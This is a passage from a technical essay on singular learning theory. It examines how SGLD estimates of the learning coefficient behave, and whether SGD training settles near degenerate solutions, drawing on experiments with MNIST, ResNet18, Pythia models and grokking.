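The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at w*. Each step moves the parameters by η/2 times the gradient of the exponent above, computed on a small batch of data, and then adds Gaussian noise of variance η to every weight. The user discards the early steps and averages the loss over the rest. A step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training.

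### What the estimator counts

With finite data and a finite number of steps, the estimator does not count every direction that contributes to λ. Suppose the loss rises as hw²/2 in some direction, so that h is the curvature. Once the sampler has settled, this direction contributes

½·h / (h + γ/(nβ))

to λ̂. If h is much larger than γ/(nβ), the contribution is close to the correct 1/2. If h is much smaller, it is close to zero, even though the direction adds 1/2 to λ. For a purely quadratic loss, the estimate is therefore half of MacKay's effective dimension, an older measure that Muta and Imaizumi point out never exceeds the Hessian rank. In practice λ̂ is closer to the tolerance-dependent coefficient λ(ε) than to λ.

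The sampler takes about 2/(η(nβh + γ)) steps to settle in a direction with curvature h. Until then, the parameter wanders freely, and after t steps the direction contributes only about ½·nβhηt to the estimate. This contribution is proportional to the curvature, even though the curvature has no effect on λ.

For the MNIST classifier, Lau and colleagues estimated λ to be on the order of 1,000, less than a thousandth of the parameter count. Their sampler ran for 400 steps with γ = 100 and η = 10⁻⁵. With n = 60,000, nβ is about 5,450, so the sampler did not have time to settle along directions with curvature below about 0.07.

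An estimate of 1,000 also means that the sampled networks had an average loss about 0.18 higher than the trained one. For the estimator to return a value near D/2, about 932,000, the average loss would have to rise by 171, while guessing at random among ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3. At this sample size, the estimator could not have returned a value near D/2 while the sampled networks still resembled the trained one, so a small ratio of λ̂ to D partly reflects the amount of data.

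There are three further difficulties:

- Step size. Steps that are too small leave the sampler short of equilibrium and the estimate too low. Steps that are too large make it numerically unstable, which inflates the estimate or ends in an error. Furman and Lau recommend a step size at which an acceptance test from a more exact sampler would pass 90–95% of the steps. (Their advice to increase the step size when the rate is lower is backwards.)
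- ReLU rescaling. Rescaling does not change λ, but no single step size suits a network that is very steep in some weights and very flat in others. Furman and Lau rescaled two adjacent layers by constants spanning eight orders of magnitude and got the same estimate each time, but only after setting a separate step size for each layer by hand, using the known constant.
- Parameters that are not minima. If the sampler finds lower loss nearby, λ̂ can even be negative. Classifiers raise a related problem. When every training label is certain, cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights, because the network can always become more confident. As it does, the curvature shrinks towards zero, and the estimate can shrink with it.

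### Accuracy where λ is known

Deep linear networks are the main test of λ estimates because Aoyagi's formula gives their exact global λ. Lau and colleagues randomly generated 545 of these networks, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices. The estimates stayed close to the exact values across the whole range, including when the network first had to be trained to reach a minimum.

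A weakness of this comparison is that the estimate is for one randomly chosen solution, while the formula gives the lowest λ on the whole solution set. If λ at the chosen solution is higher than that minimum, an estimate that matches the formula is too low.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this ambiguity by building solutions whose local coefficient they could calculate. Some were the most degenerate solutions of their network, with up to 100 million parameters. Others were generic solutions in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, for which the exact calculation is much slower. They tested five samplers:

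- Plain SGLD was accurate at generic solutions but consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. At the step sizes where its average error there was close to zero, many runs diverged.
- Two versions that adapt the step size to each weight, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, worked over a wider range of settings and were better at ranking networks by their true λ. They overestimated λ at generic solutions.

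The direction of the error therefore depends on both the sampler and the solution. If this pattern carries over to trained networks, the error of plain SGLD is relatively harmless for comparing them, because it would exaggerate a real difference between a generic solution and a highly degenerate one but not reverse it.

It is less clear what happens in nonlinear networks. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full data set at every step, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The results agreed for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. But both samplers target the same distribution, so comparing them can't detect directions that this distribution misses. In the two-parameter polynomial networks discussed earlier, where the exact λ is known, sampling underestimated it by 10% to 75%.

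Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried the samplers on single attention heads of a four-layer transformer trained on text, where they had no exact value to check the estimates against. Unlike plain SGLD, RMSPropSGLD gave consistent estimates throughout training. When the step size was too large, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without warning, whereas RMSPropSGLD failed visibly.

### Estimates for trained networks

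Lau and colleagues trained the attention-only transformer ten times, from different random seeds, on about 5 billion tokens of text. The estimated learning coefficients were a small fraction of the parameter count, 3.4 million, and varied little between seeds. The MNIST estimates were also stable over 80 training runs. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but its estimates could still be wrong, because the sampler might miss the same directions every time.

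Although the estimates of λ are low, they still support the conclusion that rescaling accounts for less than a tenth of the total reduction in the MNIST classifier. Rescaling lowers λ by 1,024. For that to be a tenth of the total, λ would have to be about 922,000, more than 900 times the estimate, and the black pixels alone lower λ below that value.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimates local learning coefficients for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points during training. It checks these estimates against how coarsely one can round a model's weights before its loss rises by 0.5.

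The link between the two comes from the volume law. Rounding every weight to a grid of spacing s confines the parameter to a cell of volume s^D. For the cell to fit inside the near-optimal region, its volume must be at most about ε^λ. The number of bits needed per weight is therefore roughly

(λ/D)·log₂(1/ε).

A model with a larger λ needs a finer rounding grid. Urdshals and colleagues found that the critical number of rounding levels rose linearly with the estimated λ over a large range of checkpoints (R² = 0.98), though they left some checkpoints out of the fits.

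This result supports using the estimates to compare checkpoints of one model, but it does not show that their absolute size is correct. A sampler that always returned a tenth of the true λ would produce an equally straight line. The tolerance is also far from the small-ε limit. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives less than half a bit per weight, and the constant terms it omits must matter a great deal. Urdshals and colleagues expect a gap between the estimated and true values.

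### Same architecture, different estimates

Networks with the same architecture can have very different estimates. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They varied one training setting at a time and repeated each run with five seeds:

| Setting | Range | Change that lowered the estimate |
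|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | Higher |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Smaller |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | More |

In each case, the networks with lower estimates also had higher test accuracy. Most of the networks reached a training loss near zero, so they could not be distinguished by training loss.

All these networks have the same parameter count D and the same architectural symmetries, so g is also the same at typical solutions. By the three-part identity, any difference in λ must then come from extra flat dimensions, higher-order flatness or irregular crossings, all of which depend on the target or the data.

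Training changes the estimates in a similar way. In the Pythia models, they rise over the range of checkpoints that Urdshals and colleagues fitted. Furman and Lau show a case where the cause is clear. A deep linear network that starts from very small weights learns maps of rank 1, 2, 3 and so on, pausing near each one. A slightly modified estimator rose each time the rank did, because the network was using more of its fixed architecture. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, studies of other networks have also found that changes in the coefficient during training correspond to changes in behaviour.

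### Could curvature explain the differences?

The argument from a fixed architecture requires that λ itself differs between the networks, but the estimates could also differ because the curvature does. For ResNet18, Lau and colleagues ran chains of at most 3,000 steps with step size 2·10⁻⁷. With 50,000 training images, these chains do not reach equilibrium in directions with curvature below about 0.7, so each of those directions contributes to the estimate roughly in proportion to its curvature. A network with lower curvature in those directions therefore gets a lower estimate even if its λ is the same.

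ResNet18 has a symmetry that could produce such a change. It normalizes the output of each convolution, so multiplying all the weights of one filter by a constant c leaves the function unchanged but divides the curvature in those weights by c². Because the loss does not depend on the length of the filter's weight vector, the gradient is perpendicular to that vector, and every plain gradient step lengthens it. Each step adds the squared learning rate times the squared norm of the gradient to the squared length. High learning rates and the noisy gradients of small batches could therefore lower the estimate just by making the weights larger.

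Another experiment by Lau and colleagues counts against this explanation. They added a penalty on the squared weights during training, and stronger penalties also gave lower estimates. A penalty makes the filters shorter and the curvature higher, which on its own would raise the estimate. But this experiment has its own bias, because they ran the sampler on the loss without the penalty, and a network trained with a penalty is not at a minimum of that loss. The sampler can then move to nearby points with lower loss, which lowers the estimate.

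Rounding the weights does not separate the two explanations for Pythia either, because a steeper loss also rises faster under rounding. Repeating the estimates with more data and longer chains would be a better test, because the effect of curvature would fade as more directions reached their full contribution of 1/2, while a difference in λ would remain.

Rank measurements do not depend on the sampler. In the MNIST networks of Lanzillotta and Hofmann, roughly 5,000 to 21,000 directions in the second and third layers had no first-order effect on the outputs, compared with 384 rescaling directions in the whole network. Even if those in the second and third layers lowered λ by only 1/4 each on average, the minimum at an exact fit, degeneracy from the data would lower λ far more than symmetry would. For ResNet18 and Pythia, the evidence that λ differs still depends on the sampler's estimates.

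### Hessian eigenvalues and estimates in small networks

Muta and Imaizumi compared Hessian eigenvalues with estimates of λ, which seems to be a way to test the estimator on nonlinear networks. Their GELU and ReLU networks had three inputs, one output, and either one hidden layer of 5 or 10 units or five hidden layers of 3 to 7 units. The target was zero. They set the last hidden layer by hand instead of training the networks, giving some units zero incoming weights and the others zero outgoing weights. All remaining weights were random.

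The GELU results roughly fit the theorem r ≤ 2λ, but the estimator would tend to give this result anyway. Where the loss is nearly quadratic, 2λ̂ is approximately the number of eigenvalues above the threshold γ/(nβ). With 1,024 inputs and γ = 1, the threshold is about 0.007. The agreement therefore shows that the sampler responds to curvature as expected, but it gives little information about the many eigenvalues close to zero.

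One possible reason the ReLU results were less clear is that a unit with zero incoming weights sits at the kink of the activation function, where the ordinary Hessian may not exist. Standard software sets the derivative of ReLU to zero there, so the eigenvalues for those weights come out as zero even though changing the weights raises the loss. The comparison cannot separate this problem from sampling errors.

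### Splitting the reduction in one network

None of these studies splits the reduction in a single trained network into a part from symmetry, a part from extra flat dimensions, and a remainder from higher-order flatness or irregular crossings. The symmetry part is easy to calculate for common architectures at typical solutions. Separating the other two requires both λ and the codimension c of the solution set. If an estimate of λ misses weakly curved directions, the remainder c/2 − λ looks too large. The codimension is just as hard to obtain, because the Hessian is zero along both quartic and flat directions.

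For a small enough task, we can separate how much each kind contributes. In Lžičař's tanh networks for addition modulo 11, the measured rank equals the number of independent outputs, 1,210. If we take the trained network's own outputs as the target, then λ = c/2 = 605, and higher-order flatness contributes nothing. Tanh units have no continuous symmetry, so the only obvious one left is that adding the same number to the scores of all 11 answers leaves their probabilities unchanged. If the output layer is linear and has a bias, this symmetry frees 65 parameters and lowers λ by 32.5.

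The rest of the reduction comes from extra flat dimensions and is much larger, since there are 4,096 weights between the two hidden layers alone. The calculation works because the task has fewer independent outputs than the network has parameters, and the network can adjust each output separately. The same approach wouldn't work for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

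## Whether training settles near the degenerate points

Many of the lowest values of λ in the preceding sections occur at special points, such as those where two units coincide or all of a unit's weights are zero. These values matter for a trained network only if training ends at or near such a point.

### The probability-zero objection

If the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, exact coincidences have probability zero. By Grohs and Trödler's theorem, permutations and sign flips are then the only ways to change almost every parameter of a tanh network without changing the function. For ReLU networks, *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) can support the objection, because it shows that permutation and rescaling can be the only such changes.

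The theorem covers networks with one output whose layers never get wider from input to last hidden layer. For each such architecture, the proof constructs a network whose function determines its weights up to permutation and rescaling. The comparison is restricted to "general" networks, which exclude various degenerate cases but include almost every parameter.

"Almost every" applies to membership of the general class, and the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) finds a set of positive volume on which ReLU networks have additional symmetries. Many of the random networks that Grigsby and colleagues sampled also seemed to have them. Some further degeneracy therefore has positive probability in deep ReLU networks, but the objection still holds for identical units, zero units and other exact coincidences.

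### What a nearby parameter inherits

λ describes the volume of the region around the solution set W₀, so a degenerate solution matters if a trained network lies close enough to be in the region around it. This can happen even if degenerate solutions have probability zero. W₀ has zero volume even in a regular model, so a random draw never lands on any solution, degenerate or not.

In the network with output w²x, the two minima act like a single quartic minimum until the number of examples n is large. Being within about n^(−1/4) of the degenerate point makes little difference, and for a million examples this distance is about 0.03.

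This reply works only if the degenerate point itself fits the target almost perfectly. If fitting the target requires two clearly different units, a network in which they coincide has a higher loss, so being near it is no advantage.

Randomly drawn parameters are also unlikely to give two hidden units nearly the same incoming weights and biases. If we draw every weight and bias in the tanh network with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units from a standard normal distribution, the chance that any of the 4,950 pairs of hidden units has incoming weights and biases within a distance of 0.1 of each other, up to sign, is less than one in a trillion. If trained networks contain such pairs, training must have produced them.

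### Free energy and gradient descent

A Bayesian posterior favours degenerate solutions automatically, because it concentrates in the region where nL + λ log n is smallest.

Gradient descent follows a single path downhill, and the volume around the endpoint does not directly affect where the path leads. For the toy loss w₁²w₂⁴, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₂² − 2w₁² constant. The path ends on the line w₁ = 0, where λ is 1/2, if this quantity is positive, and on the line w₂ = 0, where λ is 1/4, if it is negative. When the starting point is chosen uniformly from the square, the path ends on w₁ = 0 with probability about 35%, however large n is, whereas the posterior's share near that line, away from the origin, shrinks to zero as n grows.

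Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random minibatch of examples, which adds noise. If this noise were Gaussian and equally strong in every direction and at every parameter, long runs would sample from a tempered posterior, as the Langevin sampler does. Real minibatch noise varies with direction and position. Hennick and De Baerdemacker, in *Almost Bayesian*, model long runs of SGD as diffusion through a porous medium. They conclude that SGD's local steady state, if there is one, is a tempered posterior adjusted for how accessible each region is. Few runs may therefore settle in a region with a low λ if that region is hard to reach.

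### How gradient noise pulls units together

SGD is also attracted to symmetric points for a reason that does not depend on volume. If two units are identical, every minibatch gives them the same gradient, so they stay identical. The same is true of any reflection that leaves the loss on each example unchanged, because the gradient at a fixed point of the reflection has no component leading out of the fixed set.

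Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, use the term "invariant set" for a set of parameter values that SGD cannot leave. One example is the set where a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, provided the activation function is zero at zero. GELU and ReLU meet this condition, although they lack tanh's exact sign symmetry. A classifier with two hidden layers of 1,024 units has 2,048 invariant sets of this kind and 1,047,552 in which two units in the same layer have identical parameters.

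Noise can also draw the parameters towards such a set from outside. Let s be the difference between two units. Near s = 0, a gradient step on a minibatch multiplies s by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of that batch's loss in the direction of s. Suppose h is −5 for half the batches and 4 for the other half. The average curvature is −0.5, so gradient descent on the full data set pushes the units apart.

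With η = 0.1, however, each minibatch multiplies s by either 1.5 or 0.6. One step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, so after 100 steps s has typically shrunk about 200-fold. With η = 0.01, the factors are 1.05 and 0.96. Their product is 1.008, so s typically grows and the units separate. The switch from growth to shrinkage happens at η = 0.05.

Chen and colleagues derive a general condition for one direction, using a continuous approximation to SGD. The invariant set attracts nearby parameters if

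L″ + ½D″ > 0,

where L″ is the average curvature across the set and D″ measures how fast the noise grows with distance from it. D″ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. This fits the lower estimates of λ for ResNet18 at high learning rates and small batch sizes, although changes in curvature could also explain those. Chen and colleagues also report that trained deep networks often contain vanished or redundant units.

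The condition can hold when L″ is negative, so SGD can settle at a saddle point or even a local maximum of the loss. Such a point may have many redundant parameters without being a solution, and we can't infer λ at the minimum from its redundancy. The pull can also stop too early. If a network fits every training example exactly, all minibatch gradients are zero, so without weight decay SGD stops moving whether or not the network's units have merged.

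Weight decay also pulls parameters toward the fixed set. Averaging a parameter with its mirror image reduces the sum of its squared weights, unless the two already coincide. In *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, Liu Ziyin uses this to show that, under a mild smoothness condition, sufficiently strong weight decay moves every minimum into that set.

For a single ReLU unit with non-negative weights a and w, the loss with weight decay μ is (aw − θ)² + μ(w² + a²), which has its minimum at a = w = 0 once μ exceeds θ. If the unit is not needed to fit the target, θ = 0, so any positive weight decay makes both weights zero at the minimum.

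Ziyin also trained a linear regression in which each coefficient was a product of two weights. At a large learning rate, SGD set many coefficients to zero even without weight decay. Ordinary linear regression, which lacks the rescaling symmetry, did not produce sparse solutions at any learning rate.

### What the architecture alone determines

These results leave open whether symmetries produce all the sets that trap training. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, address this question for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. For typical networks with one hidden layer and an analytic, non-polynomial activation, they prove that symmetries produce every surface that gradient flow cannot leave regardless of the data and loss function. On the smaller surfaces, some units coincide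 or vanish, so the network is equivalent to a narrower one.

The theorem identifies surfaces where training can become trapped, but it does not show that training goes there. The parameters with two identical units form one such surface. Two different paths of gradient flow cannot meet, so a network that starts with distinct units can approach this surface but cannot reach it in finite time. Zhao and colleagues note that the path also depends on the target, the data and the initialization.

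Training can also move parameters away from symmetry. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that learning proceeds by jumps between states with different amounts of symmetry. The paper measures how far a parameter is from a symmetric state by its squared distance from the average of its symmetric copies. In one experiment, a network started with very small weights, so that all its units were almost identical, and learned to imitate another network. The periods of rapid learning coincided with pairs of units moving apart.

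This agrees with the results for deep linear networks, where the estimated λ rose with each new rank. It is weaker evidence that breaking the symmetry causes the learning, because a network that needs several different features cannot learn them while its units are identical. But it shows that a network can pass close to highly degenerate points early in training and end far from them.

### Degenerate points that hold training too early

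Gradient noise can also prevent SGD from reaching the most degenerate solution. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* compares SGD with the posterior on losses with one or two parameters. The models multiply the input by a polynomial u(w), and the training labels are noisy.

If the best value of u is zero, the gradient noise at a solution is proportional to the gradient of u. Where the loss rises quadratically from a line of solutions, u changes to first order across the line, so label noise keeps pushing the parameters off it. In the experiments, the full gradient then moved them back with a small step along the line, and repeating this led them to the most degenerate point. For the toy loss w₁²w₂⁴, where u = w₁w₂², the same process would move a point on the line w₁ = 0 towards w₂ = 0, where λ is 1/4 instead of 1/2.

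On another landscape, the loss rose as the fourth power of the distance from the line. The gradient of u was zero on the line, so the noise vanished there to first order. SGD stopped near the line and stayed at a constant distance from the most degenerate point, although no barrier blocked its path. The posterior kept concentrating around that point as the number of examples grew.

The one-dimensional experiments gave similar results. With a large enough learning rate, SGD escaped from a quadratic minimum to a flatter one. When both minima were degenerate, no run crossed from the less degenerate one to the more degenerate one, even with momentum.

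SGD can therefore end up in flat minima more often than in quadratic ones, without ending up most often in the flat minima with the lowest λ. These landscapes are far simpler than a neural network's. In high dimensions, the noise may have more quadratic directions to act through, so SGD could get stuck less often.

### Removing the symmetries

If symmetric points attract training, removing the symmetry should keep units from collapsing. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, test this with a method they call *syre*. Before training, they draw a fixed random vector θ₀, and then they minimize

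ℓ(θ + θ₀) + γ|θ|².

Shifting the parameters by a random vector and applying weight decay is the same as ordinary training with weight decay towards a random point instead of zero. Under mild assumptions, if the original loss has at most countably many reflection symmetries, the new objective has none with probability one. Both the shift and the weight decay are necessary, because a shift alone only moves the symmetries.

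The method doesn't change the shape of the data loss, so λ stays the same at each of its solutions. It changes only which solutions training reaches, which makes it useful for testing whether training is attracted to the degenerate points.

Ziyin and colleagues initialized ReLU networks with some hidden units identical and trained them on MNIST. Under ordinary training, the identical units could not separate, and networks that started with more of them ended with a higher loss. With *syre*, the final loss did not depend on how many units started identical.

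Another experiment used a ResNet18 with a small projection network on top. The whole model learned, without labels, to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Ziyin and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on two of its layers. The table compares ordinary training with *syre* applied to the projection network, using two sizes of random shift relative to the usual scale of the initial weights:

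| Training | Share of near-zero eigenvalues | Accuracy before the projection network | Accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 46.8% | 22.2% |
| Shift of 0.1 | 0% | 46.8% | 31.7% |
| Shift of 0.01 | 0% | 46.2% | 32.5% |

The eigenvalues measure how many independent directions the learned features use. With the smaller shift, the accuracy gap between the two layers fell from 24.6 percentage points to 13.7, so symmetry explains less than half of the original gap.

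Collapse also harmed networks trained on one task after another. Ziyin and colleagues trained a small image classifier on ten versions of MNIST, each with the pixels in a different order. Under ordinary training with weight decay, the rank of its features and its test accuracy both fell from task to task. With *syre*, both stayed roughly constant. The method also preserved the rank and performance of a controller in a walking simulation where the friction of the ground kept changing.

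But removing the symmetries does not always matter. A ResNet18 trained to classify CIFAR-10 images was about equally accurate with and without small shifts.

None of these experiments measured λ. Higher feature rank usually means a higher λ, since it leaves fewer parameters free. The experiments also show that SGD can hold a network in a collapsed state even when this increases the total loss by an amount that grows with n. By contrast, the Bayesian posterior favors a worse fit only if the reduction in λ log n is larger than the increase in total loss.

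### Grokking

The clearest reported case of λ falling during training is grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after fitting its training set. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) interprets this as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a lower λ. The posterior depends on the number of training examples, n, which stays fixed during training, so free energy can at most explain which solution is preferable. Cullen and colleagues leave the timing of the move to be explained by the dynamics of SGD.

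One study trained networks with 1,024 squaring units on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The estimated learning coefficient λ rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new examples improved. Training accuracy hardly changed during this period.

The estimates of λ may be following curvature. The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, also peaked and fell during the transition. Afterwards the trace began to rise while the estimated λ continued to fall, so the estimate does not simply follow the trace. This does not rule out an effect of curvature, because a few large eigenvalues can dominate the trace, while the sampler is also sensitive to many smaller ones.

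Cullen and colleagues' formulas give a higher λ for the generalizing solution than for the memorizing one, so they do not predict the fall. For addition modulo p with H hidden units, λ is between p(2p − 1)/2 and pH/2 for the memorizing solution and equals H(3p − 1)/2 for the generalizing one. With p = 53 and H = 1,024, the memorizing range is 2,782.5 to 27,136, and the generalizing value is 80,896.

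The first formula holds the incoming weights fixed, so the two values are not comparable. The second also counts weight changes that don't affect the output on any possible input. Each input is a pair of numbers from 0 to 52, so there are 53² = 2,809 possible inputs, each with 53 outputs. At a typical exact fit, this limits λ to about 74,400.

A lower λ is possible if many units have merged or vanished. With at most 343 distinct units, the second formula gives a λ below the top of the memorizing range. But the estimated λ at the end of training grew in proportion to network width, even though networks of every width generalized. This is evidence against a solution that uses the same number of distinct units at every width, but a constant share of the units could still have merged.

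Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tests whether free energy can predict how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among these, the change in estimated free energy was related to the logarithm of the time to grok in the expected direction, but the fit was poor. In 60 small networks that learn to store several features in few dimensions, the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

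The weak results may be partly due to the hypothesis, which is based on a law from chemistry where the rate of a reaction depends on the barrier between two states. Lakkapragada used the difference in free energy between the states instead, because there is no established way to estimate the barrier.

Another experiment in the same study casts doubt on the estimates. A polynomial of degree q has q + 1 coefficients and is a regular model, so λ = (q + 1)/2. Lakkapragada's estimates were lower, and they were lowest for the narrowest range of inputs. The sampler may miss the directions of the high-power coefficients, because high powers of a small input have almost no effect on the loss. This explanation is more likely than the paper's suggestion that a limited range creates new singularities, since two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere. The degrees also went up to about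 1,000, while each data set had only 500 examples.

Researchers also disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) lists accounts ranging from an abrupt, first-order transition to a slow, glass-like relaxation. It proposes to settle the question by varying the problem size and checking whether the change becomes sharper as the size grows, as it should in a real phase transition. A fall in the estimated λ at a single size is compatible with either account.
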